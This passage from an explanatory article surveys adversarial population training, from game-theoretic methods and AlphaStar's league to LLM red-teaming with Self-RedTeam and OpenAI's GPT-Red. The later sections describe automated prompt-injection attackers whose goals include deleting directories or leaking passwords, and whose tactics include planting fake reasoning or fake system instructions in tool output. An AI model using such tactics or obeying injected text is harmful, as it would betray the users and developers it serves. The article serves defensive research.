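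All of this depends on the game being zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs that don't cancel out, in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. Language model training often adds rewards for format or for finishing a task, so the resulting game may not be exactly zero-sum.

### Solving the game among stored strategies

Fictitious play gives every past round equal weight, including early rounds that taught the players little. In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, proposed choosing the weights more carefully. They wanted a robot to cross a mapped building while an opponent watched it through hidden sensors. The robot could randomise over paths and the opponent over sensor positions. Their method, called double oracle, works as follows:

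1. Each side starts with a pool containing one strategy.
2. A solver finds the equilibrium of the small game in which each side may use only its own pool.
3. Each side finds its best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching among all possible strategies, and adds it to its pool.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither side finds a response that it doesn't already have.

Suppose double oracle starts the two-route game with only going north in the attacker's pool and only guarding north in the defender's. The attacker adds its best response, going south. In the game restricted to these pools, the attacker now always goes south, so the defender adds guarding south. Both pools are then complete, and solving the game has each side choose between the routes with equal probability. Double oracle reaches this exact equilibrium after two additions, whereas simultaneous fictitious play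 is still oscillating around it after 10,000 rounds.

When the method stops, each side's pool already contains a best response to the other side's mixture. Each side's mixture is the best it can do with its pool, so no strategy outside the pool would do better, and the two mixtures form an equilibrium. With finitely many strategies, the method must eventually stop. Even if we stop the method early, the best attacker scores at least the value of the game against the defender's mixture, and the best defender holds the attacker's mixture to at most that value. The difference between these two scores is therefore an upper limit on the exploitability of either mixture.

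Solving the small game also keeps duplicate attackers from skewing the defender's training. Suppose a pool has nine attackers who always go north and one who always goes south. A defender trained against attackers drawn uniformly at random from the pool does best by always guarding north. It loses only 10% of its training rounds but is maximally exploitable. At the equilibrium of the small game, the southern attacker gets half the weight, however many copies of the northern one there are, and the defender guards each side half the time.

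However, the pools may have to grow until they contain every strategy, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. The robot problem needed far fewer strategies. In one test with 328 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues reached the solution in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the whole game directly. In one solution they illustrate, the opponent had 32 placements to choose from but put 99% of the probability on four of them.

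### When the best response has to be learned

The robot's planner could compute an exact best response, but nobody can do that in larger games. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to approximate the best response in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Each new policy trains against opponents drawn from the current mixture, then plays the stored opponents to fill in the table of scores. They call the method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. PSRO becomes alternating best response if the mixture contains only the latest opponent, fictitious play if every stored opponent has equal weight, and double oracle if the mixture is the equilibrium of the small game.

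Lanctot and colleagues give every stored policy at least a small probability instead of using the pure equilibrium mixture, because a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may never encounter the situations that other opponents create.

They tested a faster version, which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, in a game where two agents move around a grid and tag each other with light beams. They ran the training several times with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. The table shows how much of their combined reward pairs lost when the agents hadn't trained together.

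| Map | Each agent trained against one opponent | Mixture of ten levels | Last level alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small 2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small 3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Small 4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Training against a mixture removed most of the loss on every map. Deploying the whole mixture helped further on two maps, but on the third the last policy alone did slightly better. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the third map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6% and five cut it to 15.6%, almost as low as ten.

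The unfamiliar agents in this test came from identical training runs and weren't optimized to exploit anyone. Small-scale poker was a harder test because the researchers could compute exploitability exactly. A learned form of fictitious play eventually became less exploitable than PSRO, but PSRO won more from fixed, weaker opponents. The researchers suggest that PSRO traded some safety for the ability to adapt to different opponents.

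### Opponents whose job is to find weaknesses

The best-known use of a large pool is AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in what they call a league, which had three kinds of learner:

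- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat every other player. These were the agents meant for use.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

An exploiter can succeed with one specialised strategy that most opponents could easily beat, as long as it exposes a fault in its target. The program periodically reset the exploiters, which encouraged them to find a different strategy the next time. The league makes an adversary's tendency to settle on one strategy useful, provided that the main agents keep facing the old strategies and the restarted exploiters don't all rediscover them.

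Over 44 days, the league created almost 900 distinct players. Each of the 12 learners used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, which comes to about 16,900 chip-days, and three-quarters of the learners were exploiters that nobody intended to deploy. Few teams can afford this. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a similar league with one main agent and four exploiters, which generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30.

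AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races in online games against people. That rank measures strength against ordinary opponents, and KataGo's record shows that a system can be strong by that measure and still be exploitable. Later work also suggests that the league's exploiters missed many weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a specific goal, and reports that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

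### How much harder does a larger pool make an attack?

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured exploitability more directly. They trained players against opponent pools of different sizes, froze the players, and recorded how long a new adversary had to train before it could beat them. The opponents in a pool had the same design and reward, and differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the player, unlike in the robot experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, where opponents in larger pools got less practice.

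In one of their games, a zero-sum version of laser tag, every player trained for 25 million steps. A new adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outplay players trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to outplay players trained with 80 opponents. Players trained with 20, 40 or 60 opponents generally fell in between, although the results were noisy and each extra opponent added less than the one before.

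That protection took about 2 billion training steps, 81 times as many as self-play, because one player and 80 opponents each trained for 25 million steps. It less than doubled the amount of training an attacker needed. Czempin and Gleave argue that the defence can still be worthwhile, because a defender may have far more computing power than its attackers and can limit how often they query the system. They expect it to stop attackers with few resources, but not a government.

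Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the players from the large pools on average. The average adversary got worse against the self-play group after about 20 million steps. Some self-play players were very hard to exploit and others were easy, so training against a pool seems to have made robustness more consistent, as well as increasing the training an adversary needed for its first successful attack.

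In the second game, one player tries to reach a target whose location only its opponent knows. Adversaries could exploit players trained by self-play only after the researchers added a channel for sending meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore. Training against two opponents made the player much more robust, but training against four, eight or sixteen didn't improve it further. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a handful of broad strategies, while laser tag allows more variation. If they are right, the number of opponents a defender needs depends on how many kinds of strategy exist, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance.

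### A language model with a moving target

Co-training uses one opponent at a time, but if the defender keeps learning, the attacker faces a long series of different defenders. Liu and colleagues compared their Self-RedTeam attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. They took about 250 attacks from each near the end of training, using the same starting requests, and had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics. The effective number of tactics in the table is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the tactic distribution in bits. It equals the actual number of tactics if the attacker uses them all equally often.

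| Measure | Defender kept learning | Defender stayed fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Entropy over tactics | 2.20 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The attacker with the fixed defender nearly always wrapped its request in a detailed story or scenario, much as the AdvGRPO attacker settled on crime fiction. It also drifted from its instructions and often wrote about disinformation campaigns regardless of the original request. By the end, only about 60% of its attacks kept the harmful or harmless character of the original request.

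A moving defender made a large difference here, but the resulting attacker was still fairly narrow. Three tactics made up 82% of its attacks, and five made up 99%. By a measure of distance between texts, its attacks were 17.8% more varied than the other attacker's but only about 4% more varied than the untrained model's. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the other attacker losing variety during training.

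Tava found that co-training only delayed narrowing. The defenders may explain why this result differs from Self-RedTeam's. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success fell as the defender improved, so its usual attacks stopped working, whereas in Tava's experiment they kept working. Co-training helps only if the defender changes enough to make the attacker's current strategy fail.

When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that both sides wrote before each message, the attacks were the least varied of all, even though the defender was still learning. But less variety didn't always mean a weaker defender. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, HarmBench attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time after self-play without private reasoning and 4.6% of the time after self-play with it.

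The defenders' results favour co-training over training against a fixed set of attacks, but unevenly. In both versions below, the same Qwen model also learned to imitate the original model's good answers.

| Test | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 10.4% | 10.6% |

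The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting requests for training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of varied attacks, because the fixed attacks came from a dataset. A more direct test would train one defender on attacks from the narrow attacker and another on attacks from the varied one.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, is a much larger attempt to train one attacker against many defenders. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. It specialises in prompt injection. A round of training works like this:

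1. The program picks a task, such as a coding job or a web search, and one of several defenders.
2. The attacker receives a harmful goal, for example deleting a directory or leaking a password. It may alter one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result or a file.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on that defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to any attack that breaks the rules.
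5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for causing the failure, and the defender for resisting it and finishing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both sides.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. It did well against the defender it trained on, did worse against others, and was more likely to collapse. Adding many defenders, each robust to different attacks, gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weakness.

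The two-route game shows why testing drafts matters. Suppose an attacker faces one of two frozen defenders at random, one guarding north and the other south. If the attacker can't tell them apart, always going north succeeds half the time, and no other strategy does better, so having two defenders doesn't by itself stop it from settling on one route. If it can test a route first, it can succeed every time, but only by learning to use both.

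To check whether the attacker tailored its attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of it against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had learned to treat defenders differently. But an attacker can do this with only one strategy per defender. The developer's next model is a single defender, and training it requires a range of attacks that work against it.

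The evidence for that kind of variety is weaker. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity among attacks in the same environment, but they judged this by reading the attacks. Their appendices print examples but give no strategy count, entropy or average distance. In at least three of the eight randomly chosen examples, text planted in a tool's output imitates the defender's reasoning. The appendices also describe test sets built from separate attackers that each specialised, one in fake reasoning, another in fake system instructions and a third in odd formatting. Some of the variety in OpenAI's attacks therefore came from combining several narrow attackers, as in a league.

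Other results suggest that the attacker improved over time rather than only cycling through the same strategies. In a smaller experiment, its success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. An attacker that was only cycling would have lost its ability to beat some of the older defenders.

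### Did the defenders hold up?

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and had been using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. For one test, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area of work, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did best.

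GPT-5.6 did better on some other tests. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading error. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that used chat messages containing fake reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had trained without attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors.

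These are large improvements, and the human attacks were written independently of GPT-Red. But they were also written before GPT-5.6 existed, so they weren't adapted to its weaknesses. Most of the other tests used attacks from GPT-Red or related attackers. GPT-Red is a stronger test than a fixed list of attacks because it can test drafts and adjust them to a new defender. However, GPT-5.6 had already trained on the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as the Go researchers did against each repaired version of KataGo.

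They also didn't train a comparable model on attacks from a single-defender attacker. GPT-5.6 differs from older models in many ways besides the pool, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from having many defenders.

### What a pool can leave out

How varied a pool is depends on how its attackers are trained. Suppose each new attacker has an independent 5% chance of discovering the southern route. The chance that none of them finds it is 36% in a pool of 20 and less than 2% in a pool of 80. But attackers that start from the same model with the same reward aren't independent, and may all favour the same attack. Czempin and Gleave ask whether a smaller pool trained for maximum variety would work as well.

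Each new member adds computation because it has to be trained, and methods that solve the small game also need its score against the stored opponents. If each side has K strategies and adds one more, the table needs 2K + 1 new scores. The whole table grows exponentially with the number of players. In their parallel version, Lanctot and colleagues avoided storing the table by estimating the weights during play, which lost some accuracy.

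The most serious difficulty is that double oracle's guarantee depends on an exact search of a finite set of strategies. An attacker's messages to a language model can be so long and varied that no pool could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The search is also approximate, so one learned attacker may miss a weakness that another finds. KataGo still lost to a new ring attack after nine rounds of retraining.

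The pool doesn't need to cover every attack if the defender learns a rule that applies to all of them, like the gate that blocks both routes. There may be such a rule for prompt injection, because an instruction inside a search result or file has no authority, however it is worded. In several of OpenAI's printed examples, the attacks look quite different, but GPT-5.6 notes each time that the tool's output contains an injected instruction and ignores it. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the high scores on attacks written by people. A harmful request sent directly by a user is harder to handle this way, because the defender has to judge the content of the request as well as its source. A large pool could therefore be much more effective against prompt injections than against jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red has so far had less training.
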